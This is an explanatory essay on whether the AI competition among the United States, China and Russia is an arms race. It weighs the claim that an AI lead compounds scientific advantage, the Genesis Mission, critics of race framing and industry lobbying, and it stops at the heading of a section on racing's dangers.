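# The AI Arms Race among the United States, China and Russia, and the Claim That AI Compounds Scientific Advantage

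## What an arms race is, and how AI came to be called one

An arms race is a build-up in which rival states respond to each other by arming faster than they otherwise would. Standard examples are the battleship contest between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Since the late 2010s, many politicians, military officials and AI developers have applied the term to artificial intelligence. They usually mean a contest between the United States and China, with Russia some way behind.

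Much of the case for treating AI as an arms race rests on the claim that a lead in AI compounds, meaning that being ahead makes the leader's further progress faster than the follower's. AI can help with research in many fields, including AI itself, so a country that moved ahead might use its lead to move further ahead. A battleship, by contrast, makes a navy stronger but does not help the shipyard design the next one. If leads in AI do compound, a country that falls slightly behind now could be far behind later. Otherwise, the rivalry looks more like older competition over industry and trade.

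### Origin and definitions of the term

Most scholars date arms races to the nineteenth century, according to Joseph Maiolo's introduction to Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson's *Arms Races in International Politics* (2016). Industrial production had begun to change weapons so quickly that armies and navies feared falling behind. The metaphor reached the British House of Commons in March 1894, when William Randal Cremer, a Radical member who campaigned for international arbitration, attacked increases in the navy's budget as a "mad race of naval expenditures". In 1908 Lord Esher, a courtier and military lobbyist, wanted Britain to win the naval race by building two ships for every German one. People now use the term for AI in both ways, some as a warning and others as a call to build more.

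The American political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race in 1958 as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. In 1971 the strategist Colin Gray added conditions: the parties see each other as adversaries, they increase or improve their weapons rapidly, and they shape their forces taking into account what the other has done and may do. Barry Buzan and Eric Herring later distinguished racing from "maintenance", the routine upgrading of armed forces in normal times. As Mahnken and colleagues report it, Buzan and Herring consider states to be in an arms race only when they are going "flat out or almost flat out" in competitive military investment.

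These conditions exclude much ordinary hostility. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union saw each other as the main enemy, followed each other's weapons programmes closely and worried about their relative strength, but denied that these facts alone made an arms race. He suggested that the concept might be mainly a metaphor. Yet in the same essay he wrote that an arms race was under way, in which the Soviet Union had been running and the United States had chosen to jog. His hesitation suggests that the term can be applied loosely.

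Ordinary technological competition differs from an arms race, although it can change the balance of power just as much. Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives the example of the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per head, while Russia's rose by 7 percent. That growth led to military power. But firms built most of the factories and railways to make money, and a country could gain from them whether or not its rivals built them too.

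An arms race also has no finish line. In the contest to land people on the Moon, the first country to get there would win. In an arms race, what counts is strength relative to the rival, and the contest can last as long as the rivalry. Arguments about AI often mix the two kinds of race, though evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Someone who wants the United States to build a machine of superhuman ability before China does is describing a race with a finish line, whereas a general who wants more autonomous drones than the other side is describing an arms race.

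### Three tests

Three tests follow from the definitions, and all of them have to be met:

1. Each side aims its plans at the other.
2. Each side builds up faster than normal.
3. One side's moves answer the other's.

Strategy papers, budget requests and the choice of weapons can show which rival a state is planning against. The political scientist Michael Wallace, whose 1979 definition Scharre uses, applied the term "arms race" only to states with roughly comparable capabilities whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably fit this definition. Russia fits less well because its AI industry is far smaller. Mutual focus is probably the easiest condition to meet, since most serious rivals plan against each other, and Gray argued that they can do so without racing.

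Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 20 to 25 percent. A budget that grows by 5 percent a year doubles in about fourteen years, while one that grows by 20 percent doubles in under four. Other scholars set a different threshold or none, but their definitions also include rapid growth.

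This is harder to measure for AI than for battleships, because the same AI model may help a hospital, a bank and an army. Counting only military spending on AI leaves out most of the money in the field, while including private investment gives a much larger total, most of which pays for things that are not weapons. Scharre concludes that private spending weakens the case for calling this an *arms* race. That is right as a matter of definition, but it leaves open how much military strength a state could later draw from a large civilian industry, which is often what people who speak of a race have in mind.

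The last test is whether one side acts in response to the other. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, said in 1967 that a nuclear build-up on either side necessarily set off a reaction on the other. Scholars call this the action-reaction model. Gray thought that it fitted the Soviet Union badly. Soviet weapons programmes followed the country's five-year planning cycle, and Moscow responded to the overall level of American defence effort more than to particular American weapons. A real response may therefore be slow, and may appear in total budgets before it appears in any one programme.

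Two countries can build up their arms at the same time without reacting to each other. Mahnken and colleagues set the action-reaction model beside two others. In one, arms makers, armed services and electoral politics push up spending from within each country. In the other, laboratories keep producing inventions that governments dare not ignore. All three can operate together, but if the pressure comes mainly from home, the result may be what *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls parallel modernisation. This is plausible for AI, because companies in both countries have strong commercial reasons to build better models whatever the other country does. Timing alone is therefore weak evidence of an arms race, and a convincing case would show that a government did something it would not have done without the rival's move.

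A build-up could meet all three tests and still be justified. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) argues that when a state's surroundings require a build-up, arming is the best way to protect itself, even if war may follow. In his view, a race is dangerous when a state arms more than its situation calls for, because this makes war more likely for no good reason. Arms races do not always end in war, and Gray noted that some wars had followed arms races while others had not. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* adds that arms races within an existing rivalry are associated with a markedly higher chance of war, and it places the AI competition between the United States and China in that category.

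### The security dilemma

States can arm against each other even if none of them wants to attack, because steps one state takes for its own safety can make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. This is the security dilemma. Its best-known treatment is *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis.

Suppose a country fears an invasion and moves tanks to its border for defence. The neighbour's generals see tanks that could cross the border in an hour and cannot be sure they are meant for defence, so they bring up tanks of their own. The first country takes this as proof that its fears were justified and sends more. Both have spent money, and neither is safer than before. Glaser (1997) explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that this is how states with compatible basic goals can end up in competition and even at war.

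The dilemma is stronger in some conditions than in others. Jervis argued that states cooperate more readily when they would lose little if the other side cheated, when both gain a lot from mutual restraint, and when each expects the other to cooperate. A government's beliefs about a rival can therefore matter as much as what the rival is doing.

A security dilemma does not always lead to an arms race, because a state may answer a rival's new weapon with a modest purchase within normal spending. An arms race can also start without a security dilemma, when a state plans a conquest and its neighbours correctly understand its intentions. Scharre considers the security dilemma the better description of military AI. If one army automates its decisions to react faster, its opponent may feel obliged to automate too, even if machines make worse decisions than officers would. Both armies could end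 up with less control over a war and no advantage in speed.

### How the term came to cover AI

A few terms recur in the debate. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers train and run these models with compute, or computing power, which depends on advanced chips and electricity. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses across the whole economy and leads to further inventions.

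In a 2015 open letter, prominent AI and robotics researchers warned of a "global AI arms race" in autonomous weapons, using "arms" in its usual sense. People soon used the term more loosely. At a Democratic presidential debate in 2019, the candidate Andrew Yang said that the United States was potentially losing the AI arms race to China. According to *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019), he cited China's access to data and its investment in research. By 2025 the argument had extended to domestic regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules.

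The same work argues that talk of a race is a political tool as well as a description, since it makes regulation at home look like help for a rival. Politicians do use it that way, but the claim may still be true, so the tests above still have to be applied to what governments do.

Some of the main events in the rivalry are:

- July 2017: China's government publishes a national AI plan with the goal of world leadership by 2030.
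- September 2017: Russian president Vladimir Putin remarks that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.
- March 2021: The US National Security Commission on AI issues its final report, which urges the country to compete harder and the armed forces to adopt AI.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a model that comes close to leading American ones on reasoning tasks.
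- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan, under the title "Winning the Race".
- September 2026: Donald Trump and Xi Jinping hold a summit, and their governments agree to a dialogue on AI.

### Three views and what divides them

Some people think the race is real and must be won. They expect the leading country to gain economic and military power that others could not match, and some expect a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for that country to impose its will on all rivals. They conclude that the United States and its allies should reach that position before China does, and a few have proposed a government-led effort modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

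Another view is that there is no race to win. James Lewis, in CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, argues that AI is a software tool and not a weapon, that nobody agrees on how to measure who is ahead, and that most of the competition is between businesses. Scharre, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, describes an "adoption competition", in which the armed forces that are best at using AI gain the advantage. Both think the countries are still competing. Pascal and Hwang recommend a mixture of competition and cooperation.

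The third view is that racing is self-defeating. Governments and companies in a hurry may skip safety tests, and a state that arms against a rival it wrongly believes is racing may cause that rival to start. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. A person can hold both this view and the second, as Scharre partly does. He denies that there is an arms race but worries that belief in one will lead armies to field unsafe systems.

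People who want to win the race rely most on the claim that AI compounds scientific advantage. For that claim to support their case, AI must speed up science broadly, not only in a few fields with plentiful data, and the leader must keep what it learns, even though knowledge passes to rivals through publication, copying, hiring and theft. Earlier military technologies offer some evidence on how long such leads last. People who deny that there is a race rely more on evidence about whether Beijing is seeking superintelligence or mainly wants AI in its factories and public services, and about what the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are buying. People who argue that racing is self-defeating must explain how states that would prefer restraint end up racing anyway, and offer some evidence that Washington and Beijing can hold back.

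## The case that AI multiplies all research and that the leader will pull away

The case for racing begins with how research works and ends with a conclusion about national policy. Few of the people who make it state every step. Set out in full, with what each step would need in order to be true, it runs as follows:

1. Research is largely cognitive work. This holds if progress depends mainly on reading, reasoning, designing and calculating, and less on equipment, materials and the time that experiments take.
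2. AI can do a growing share of that work. It would have to carry out long, open-ended projects reliably, and eventually help choose which questions to pursue.
3. AI therefore raises output in every field, including weapons and AI itself. The parts of research that AI cannot do must not hold back the rest.
4. Those gains feed back into better AI. Each improvement must make the next one easier to find, even as researchers use up the easy ideas.
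5. The leader's lead therefore grows. The leader must keep enough of what it learns away from rivals, and must have the chips and electricity to use it.
6. A large enough lead gives lasting military superiority. The leader must turn knowledge into weapons and trained forces before the rival catches up, and the rival must lack a cheap answer, such as nuclear missiles that would survive a first strike.
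7. A country must therefore be first. For this to follow, the race must be winnable, and running it must be less dangerous than coming second.

Each premise depends on the ones before it, so modest doubts add up. If each of the six has an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is about 26 percent. Supporters can reply that a one-in-four chance of permanent military inferiority would still justify a very large effort.

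### A century of progress in ten years

Some writers who do not call for a race support the early steps of the argument. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably produce a hundred years' worth of technological progress, at the pace of the past century, in less than ten years, provided that developers keep scaling up AI and do not collectively agree to slow down.

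They start from the growth of research effort, which for humans is about 4 percent a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the compute available for running models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends let developers run about 25 times as many copies each year as the year before. While AI does only a small part of the world's research, this growth hardly affects the total. Once AI does as much research as people do, which they think likely within two decades, the same growth would raise the total very quickly.

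Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and large numbers of them working at once get in each other's way. After allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to nearly double every year, reaching about 600 times its starting level. They raise the requirement to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing, AI research effort still rises about ten millionfold in the decade after it matches human effort, which is a thousand times the required increase.

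The margin is wide, but it comes from extending growth rates for a decade beyond a point that AI has not yet reached. The allowance for experiments is also a guess. A drug trial that must follow patients for five years takes five years no matter how many AI researchers analyse the results. The paper accepts that progress would be uneven, with mathematics, computer science and computational biology speeding up more than drug development or high-energy physics. It argues that a century's worth of progress could still occur on average, even if some fields hardly moved. That average would be less useful to a military whose new weapon depended on one of the slow fields.

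They are less confident that AI would keep improving itself. They put the chance that AI research on AI software would lead to accelerating progress at roughly even. Their conservative scenario leaves this feedback out, so the forecast of a century of progress in a decade can hold without it. The forecast is for the whole world and does not show that one country would pull away from another.

The authors also do not want one country to do so. They recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across countries. They warn that whoever controls superintelligence could seize power over everyone else.

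AI researchers have been divided on the feedback argument. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked about the claim that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research and development. The median respondent put the chance that this was broadly correct at 41 to 60 percent. The median estimate of the chance of explosive progress was 20 percent within two years of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks, and 80 percent within thirty years. These answers had barely changed since 2016. They are opinions about a hypothetical future, but they show that the idea had serious support among specialists well before it became common in Washington.

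### Faster research and a growing lead

The argument has a weak version, in which AI speeds up research in every field, and a strong version, in which the leader's advantage helps it pull further ahead. Politicians often cite evidence for the weak version to support conclusions that depend on the strong one.

Suppose that one country is two years ahead of another, and that AI makes research ten times as fast in both. The follower still reaches each discovery two years after the leader, but two years now bring as much progress as twenty did before, so for a while the leader's weapons could be far better. In the strong version of the argument, better AI also makes the leader's research faster than the follower's, so the gap grows from two years to three and then five.

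The weak version is enough to justify spending on AI for laboratories, preparing scientific data for AI and training scientists to use it, because a country gains from these measures whatever its rival does. The weak version also gives some support for denying China advanced chips, since slower research there would mean slower military research too. But a government would have to weigh that delay against lost sales and the encouragement a ban gives Chinese chipmakers. If the strong version is right, the delay would grow by itself and could outweigh almost any drawback of a ban.

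A crash programme to reach AGI before China is justified only if something close to the strong version of the claim is true. The same applies to relaxing safety rules to save a few months, because a few months matter little if the rival soon catches up. The one exception is a government that expects to use a brief lead in superintelligence to disarm its rivals before they catch up. The lead would not have to keep growing, but it would have to be very large, and the government would have to be willing to act on it.

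### How Americans have made the case

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as chair. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* (2021) borrowed Thomas Edison's description of electricity and called AI "a field of fields". It denied that AI was a single breakthrough like a stealth bomber, or that the contest resembled the race to the Moon. This is mostly the weak version, but the commissioners drew an urgent conclusion from it. The covering letter, NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, opened by warning that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The Washington Times (2021) reported that the commissioners also wrote that "we must win the AI competition".

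Schmidt moved closer to the strong version in "Innovation Power", his 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay. He argued that countries were equal once they had mastered earlier technologies such as steel, steam power and nuclear fission, but that AI is different because it is a platform for inventions that can lead to further inventions. He added that AI could carry out each stage of a military decision faster than people, so armies that relied on human chains of command would lose to armies that combined people with machines. His contrast with the past is too sharp, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. AI may have this property to a much greater degree, but Schmidt does not show how much greater.

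After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a more dramatic form of the argument spread among officials in the Biden administration. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which criticizes the idea of a race, traces this argument to the beliefs that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. On this view, chip export controls were a way to keep China from getting there first.

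Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in his 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness". He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". As Transformer recounts, he wanted the United States to spend on the order of a trillion dollars on compute and energy to stay ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites him among writers who argue that reaching superintelligence first could let a state take over the world. His case therefore depends on the later steps of the argument, in which a research lead turns into military dominance.

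Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", and credited the idea to a draft from the research organisation RAND. According to Transformer, a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Those that did not would face a superior military equipped with AI.

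The entente would need a lead that lasted long enough to use in bargaining. Its members would also have to stay united, even though some might profit from selling chips to the other side. And they would need a way to share the economic benefits with rivals without giving away the abilities behind them, since otherwise sharing would erode their lead. Unlike a plan simply to finish first, Amodei's plan at least gives rivals something to gain by cooperating.

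A few months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published a 2024 report that recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The comparison with the atomic bomb fits the view that the race has an end point better than it fits Schmidt's argument. He had contrasted AI with nuclear fission because rivals could catch up once they mastered fission.

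The Trump administration still talks about a race but has often meant something else by winning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of AI infrastructure and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. At the launch event, Donald Trump said of the race, "America is going to win it," Axios reported in *AI's global race in the dark*. He has also said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the White House adviser David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction.

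Selling more chips and software than China is a commercial goal that makes sense whether or not a lead in AI compounds. It can even favor selling chips to China, and Sacks preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips. Someone who expected a lead to compound would instead see each advanced chip sold to China as help for the follower. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave another reason to come first when he wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting another nation set the global standard. His argument could hold even if the two countries' research advanced at the same speed.

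### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which made faster research a national programme. The order opens by stating that America is in a race for global technology dominance in AI, and it compares the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It puts the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, in charge of a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. Researchers are to train models on federal data, use AI agents to test hypotheses, and automate parts of their work.

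The order gave the Secretary of Energy these deadlines:

- 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technological challenges of national importance.
- 90 days to identify the computing resources available.
- 120 days to choose the first datasets and models, and to plan how to add more.
- 240 days to review which laboratories could run robotic experiments under AI direction.
- 270 days to try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge.

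The programme reflects several steps of the argument. Its priority fields include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and better semiconductors would support better AI. The order also requires strict vetting of users and compliance with export controls, which could help the United States keep what it learns to itself, but it also calls for officials to look for chances to collaborate with other countries.

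The order contains no numerical target for research productivity, but the Department of Energy set one in a press release quoted by McKenzie (2025): to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7 percent a year, far below the tenfold acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast. The mission could therefore meet its target without anything like an intelligence explosion, and without widening the American lead if China's research sped up as much.

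By July 2026 the list of challenges had grown to 33, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). One new challenge is to use AI agents to speed up the design of weapons components. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and more than $1.3 billion in the next. After several delays, the Energy Department showed its platform in a pre-recorded video in July, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*.

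The Department of Energy announced the first 278 projects in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). They include a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. In October the department announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six smaller projects, and put the first year's total at 297 projects. That announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" for work such as simulating a fusion device and expanding a database of RNA structures. These are specialised research tools, not superintelligence in the usual sense. The number of projects is also a poor measure of productivity, which will depend on what the teams discover and how much effort it takes them.

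Money was the Genesis Mission's main constraint in November 2026. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the mission, told FedScoop in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that its funding was too small for the impact it ought to have. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support. In MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Gil put annual U.S. spending on research and development at $1 trillion, so the combined support was less than 1 percent of that total. To double the productivity of all U.S. research and development, the new methods would have to spread far beyond the projects the mission funds.

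Zhang (2026) wrote in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil also disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to the mission. Both chambers of Congress had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. The Senate's appropriations committee instead proposed capping funding for mission-related work at about $468 million, and Congress had not yet agreed on a final figure.

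## The case that there is no race to win

In his order creating the Genesis Mission, Trump assumes that America is in a race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, two American law professors, argue that it is not. They accept that the United States and China compete over AI and that an American lead is worth having, much as in any other global industry. But they deny that either country can win, and they object when politicians use the hope of winning as a reason not to weigh the costs and benefits of regulating AI.

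The AI Action Plan compares the contest to the race to the Moon, which ended when American astronauts landed there. Arbel and Tokson see no such endpoint in AI. If one country builds a more powerful system, the other keeps working and soon builds something similar. They argue that a country could win permanently only by using its lead to stop its rival from ever catching up, which would mean conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted. They ask politicians who have this in mind to say so openly. Most people who talk about winning propose none of these things, which suggests that they have not decided what winning would mean.

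Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, doubts that even superintelligence would end the contest. In remarks published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he says he expects Chinese laboratories to follow American ones closely, and points out that the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself. He makes an exception for an advantage so large that it is immediately decisive.

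### Why a lead might not last

Leakage, the passing of a leader's knowledge to rivals, makes a lead in AI hard to keep. Arbel and Tokson's main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which used extra computing to work through a problem before answering. Researchers had long suspected that this would help but did not know how much. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release itself showed rivals that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

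They conclude from this that a breakthrough by the leader may shrink its lead, and that the faster America moves, the sooner China will have comparable systems. Before o1, much of the American lead rested on chips, data and money. The new model showed that better algorithms could also bring large gains, and Chinese laboratories could compete on algorithms more easily than on chips.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips. Both technologies depend on factories, large investments and practical skill that is hard to write down, whereas AI research spreads through papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers. But frontier models run on chips made with extreme ultraviolet lithography, so the algorithms may spread quickly while the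 hardware advantage lasts much longer.

Being first may bring little advantage in business, too. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which protects the company that gets ahead. AI models have few such network effects, and many customers switch between them based on cost and convenience. In the Brookings Institution podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the former White House official R. David Edelman says that some American companies privately admit to using Chinese models, despite their misgivings, because they cost about 5 percent as much. This evidence is only anecdotal, and Arbel and Tokson accept that some companies might still find a lasting advantage in speed, cost or ability. Their argument also applies better to models than to the whole "American technology stack" that David Sacks wants the world to use, since customers may find chips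 and data centres harder to replace.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to doubt the value of being first. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades because people and institutions change slowly. If so, adoption matters most, meaning the spread of AI through a country's own economy or armed forces. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued for the importance of adoption from the history of earlier technologies. Edelman similarly says that while Americans look at benchmark scores, the Chinese "are wiring the factory floor". This argument would be weaker if AI could do much of the work of adoption itself, such as rewriting a company's old software.

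### Several contests at once

Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's policy chief under Joe Biden, objects mainly to the idea of a single race. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, he divides the competition into four areas:

- The most advanced models.
- The data centres and chips needed to train and run them.
- Influence over which technologies and standards the world uses.
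- The use of AI in physical systems, such as robots, factories and weapons.

An edge in one area does not automatically bring an edge in the others, so each country could lead in some of them. Kahl thinks American companies still make the best models, but that the difference is already marginal for everyday tasks such as translation and routine coding. The United States has a larger advantage in compute, with US firms controlling roughly 70 percent of the world's total and Chinese firms around 10 percent. Chinese companies could gain ground by selling cheaper models abroad and putting AI into machines. Kahl calls the likely result an asymmetric form of bipolarity, in which two AI powers have different strengths. He thinks Trump's decision in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, made this outcome more likely.

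Kahl does not deny that the two countries are rivals, and he wants the United States to prepare for a long competition while working with China on shared risks. Six months earlier, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Mitre counted "at least five distinct AI races", including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy.

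Compute is a weak point in his division, because developers need it for robots and weapons as well as for chatbots. A sevenfold advantage in compute could help in several contests at once. People who believe that leads in AI compound would go further and say that the contest over models able to do research will decide all the others. The present balance of strengths cannot show whether they are right, because AI does not yet do most of the research in robotics or weapons.

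### Who promoted the idea of a race

If there is no race, its critics need to explain why so many people in Washington believe in one. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the idea to get policies they wanted. Liu's article in Transformer, which draws on the study, compares what companies told the public and the government with the contracts, funding and rules they were seeking. The episodes include:

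- **2017:** According to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- **2018:** Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors.
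- **2021 to 2024:** The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more military spending on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million to $1.8 billion, and Scale AI received a $249 million deal.
- **2024:** A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".
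- **2025:** OpenAI's comments on the coming AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip exports so that China would not build powerful AI first, while Nvidia said America would win by selling its technology to the world. This supports the suspicion that the idea of a race can justify almost anything. It also makes a single coordinated campaign less likely, since the companies' interests conflicted.

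Ó hÉigeartaigh also concludes, in a line quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argues that this story is false but could be self-fulfilling. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke repeat the point in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) disagrees. He sees two "barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers.

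The history of lobbying does not show which of them is right. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, and the drug may still work, but the profit is a reason to run an independent trial. Similarly, the lobbying is a reason to check claims about China against what China does. The critics also have financial ties. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported two of the research organisations that Liu describes as shaping Biden's policy, although in this case she is criticising other recipients of her funder's grants.

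It is also hard to tell how much the companies persuaded officials and how much officials already agreed with them. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks (2025) attribute the similar talk of a cold war over AI largely to state actors and policy commentators, who see AI's military uses as vital to national security. Companies that wanted contracts may have been talking to officials who already held this view.

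The language of rivalry also came from China. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes China's 2017 national plan, which called AI "a new focus of international competition" and aimed to "firmly seize the strategic initiative". Edelman thinks that both sides use the idea of a race for their own purposes, but that it is "more baked into the dynamic in China", while in the United States it serves more to justify policies after the fact. This evidence is enough to reject the broad claim that American companies invented the rivalry. It does not refute Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim about superintelligence, because the plan's goals were leadership in AI and a $150 billion industry.

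### The criticism in Chinese state media

Chinese state media also object to talk of a race. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion article by Edemilson Paraná in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, criticises the term at length. It reports that Trump and Xi, who met in Washington in September 2026, said their countries should "leverage respective strengths rather than guard against each other". That wording is the magazine's own account of the talks.

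Paraná writes that the language of an AI race is "not politically neutral", because Americans use it to justify investment in data centres, light regulation and the position of leading American companies. He argues that going faster looks rational to both sides if each assumes that the other will exploit any restraint. He does not deny that the technological rivalry is real, and he does not expect it to soften.

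His argument is close to Arbel and Tokson's, but the Chinese government clearly stands to benefit from it, since American officials justify export controls partly by the need to win the race. Paraná also describes a cycle in which American restrictions and acceleration strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and China's advances then alarm Washington. That drive began before the chip controls of October 2022. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the 2017 plan already listed a lack of "high-end chips" as a weakness, and that China's industry ministry made chips for training AI a priority. The American controls may have strengthened a policy China would have followed anyway.

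### What the argument leaves open

Arms races have no finish line, so the lack of one in AI counts against comparisons with the Moon landing but not against comparisons with an arms race. Arbel and Tokson themselves describe military AI as "an ongoing accumulation of dangerous capabilities", which is close to the usual definition of an arms race. They may be right that nobody can win, but each side could still be arming faster because of the other.

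They also argue that belief in a race can create one by setting off a security dilemma. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a "snowball effect" of this kind, in which tighter American controls push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. But if talk of racing can start a race, years of such talk, followed by export controls and Chinese countermeasures, may already have started one. Ending it would take more than dropping the word, because a government that wanted to slow down would also need some reason to expect its rival to do the same.

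Arbel and Tokson concede that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI and then does that research better still, could give the leader a durable advantage. They think that this would require exponential progress, and that otherwise rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. A simple example shows how much depends on the rate. Suppose the follower starts one year after the leader:

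- If each year brings half as much progress as the year before, the gap halves every year.
- If progress is steady, the gap stays the same unless leakage closes it.
- If ability doubles every year, the follower always has half the leader's ability, and the absolute gap doubles every year.

Rivals would soon catch up only in the first case. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, partly because hardware, industrial capacity and electricity will limit progress, and they think China may have an advantage in some of these. China is adding electricity supply faster than the United States, but by Kahl's figures, American companies have about seven times as much compute. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that the chance of accelerating progress is roughly even, the exception is a serious possibility.

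## The case that racing is dangerous and self-defeating

The critics in the last section doubt that there is a race to win. Others accept that superintelligence could arrive soon and let one country dominate all the others, but argue that racing toward it would make a country less safe. If they are right, the prospect of a decisive lead, which is the strongest reason to race, also counts against racing.

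### The Manhattan Trap

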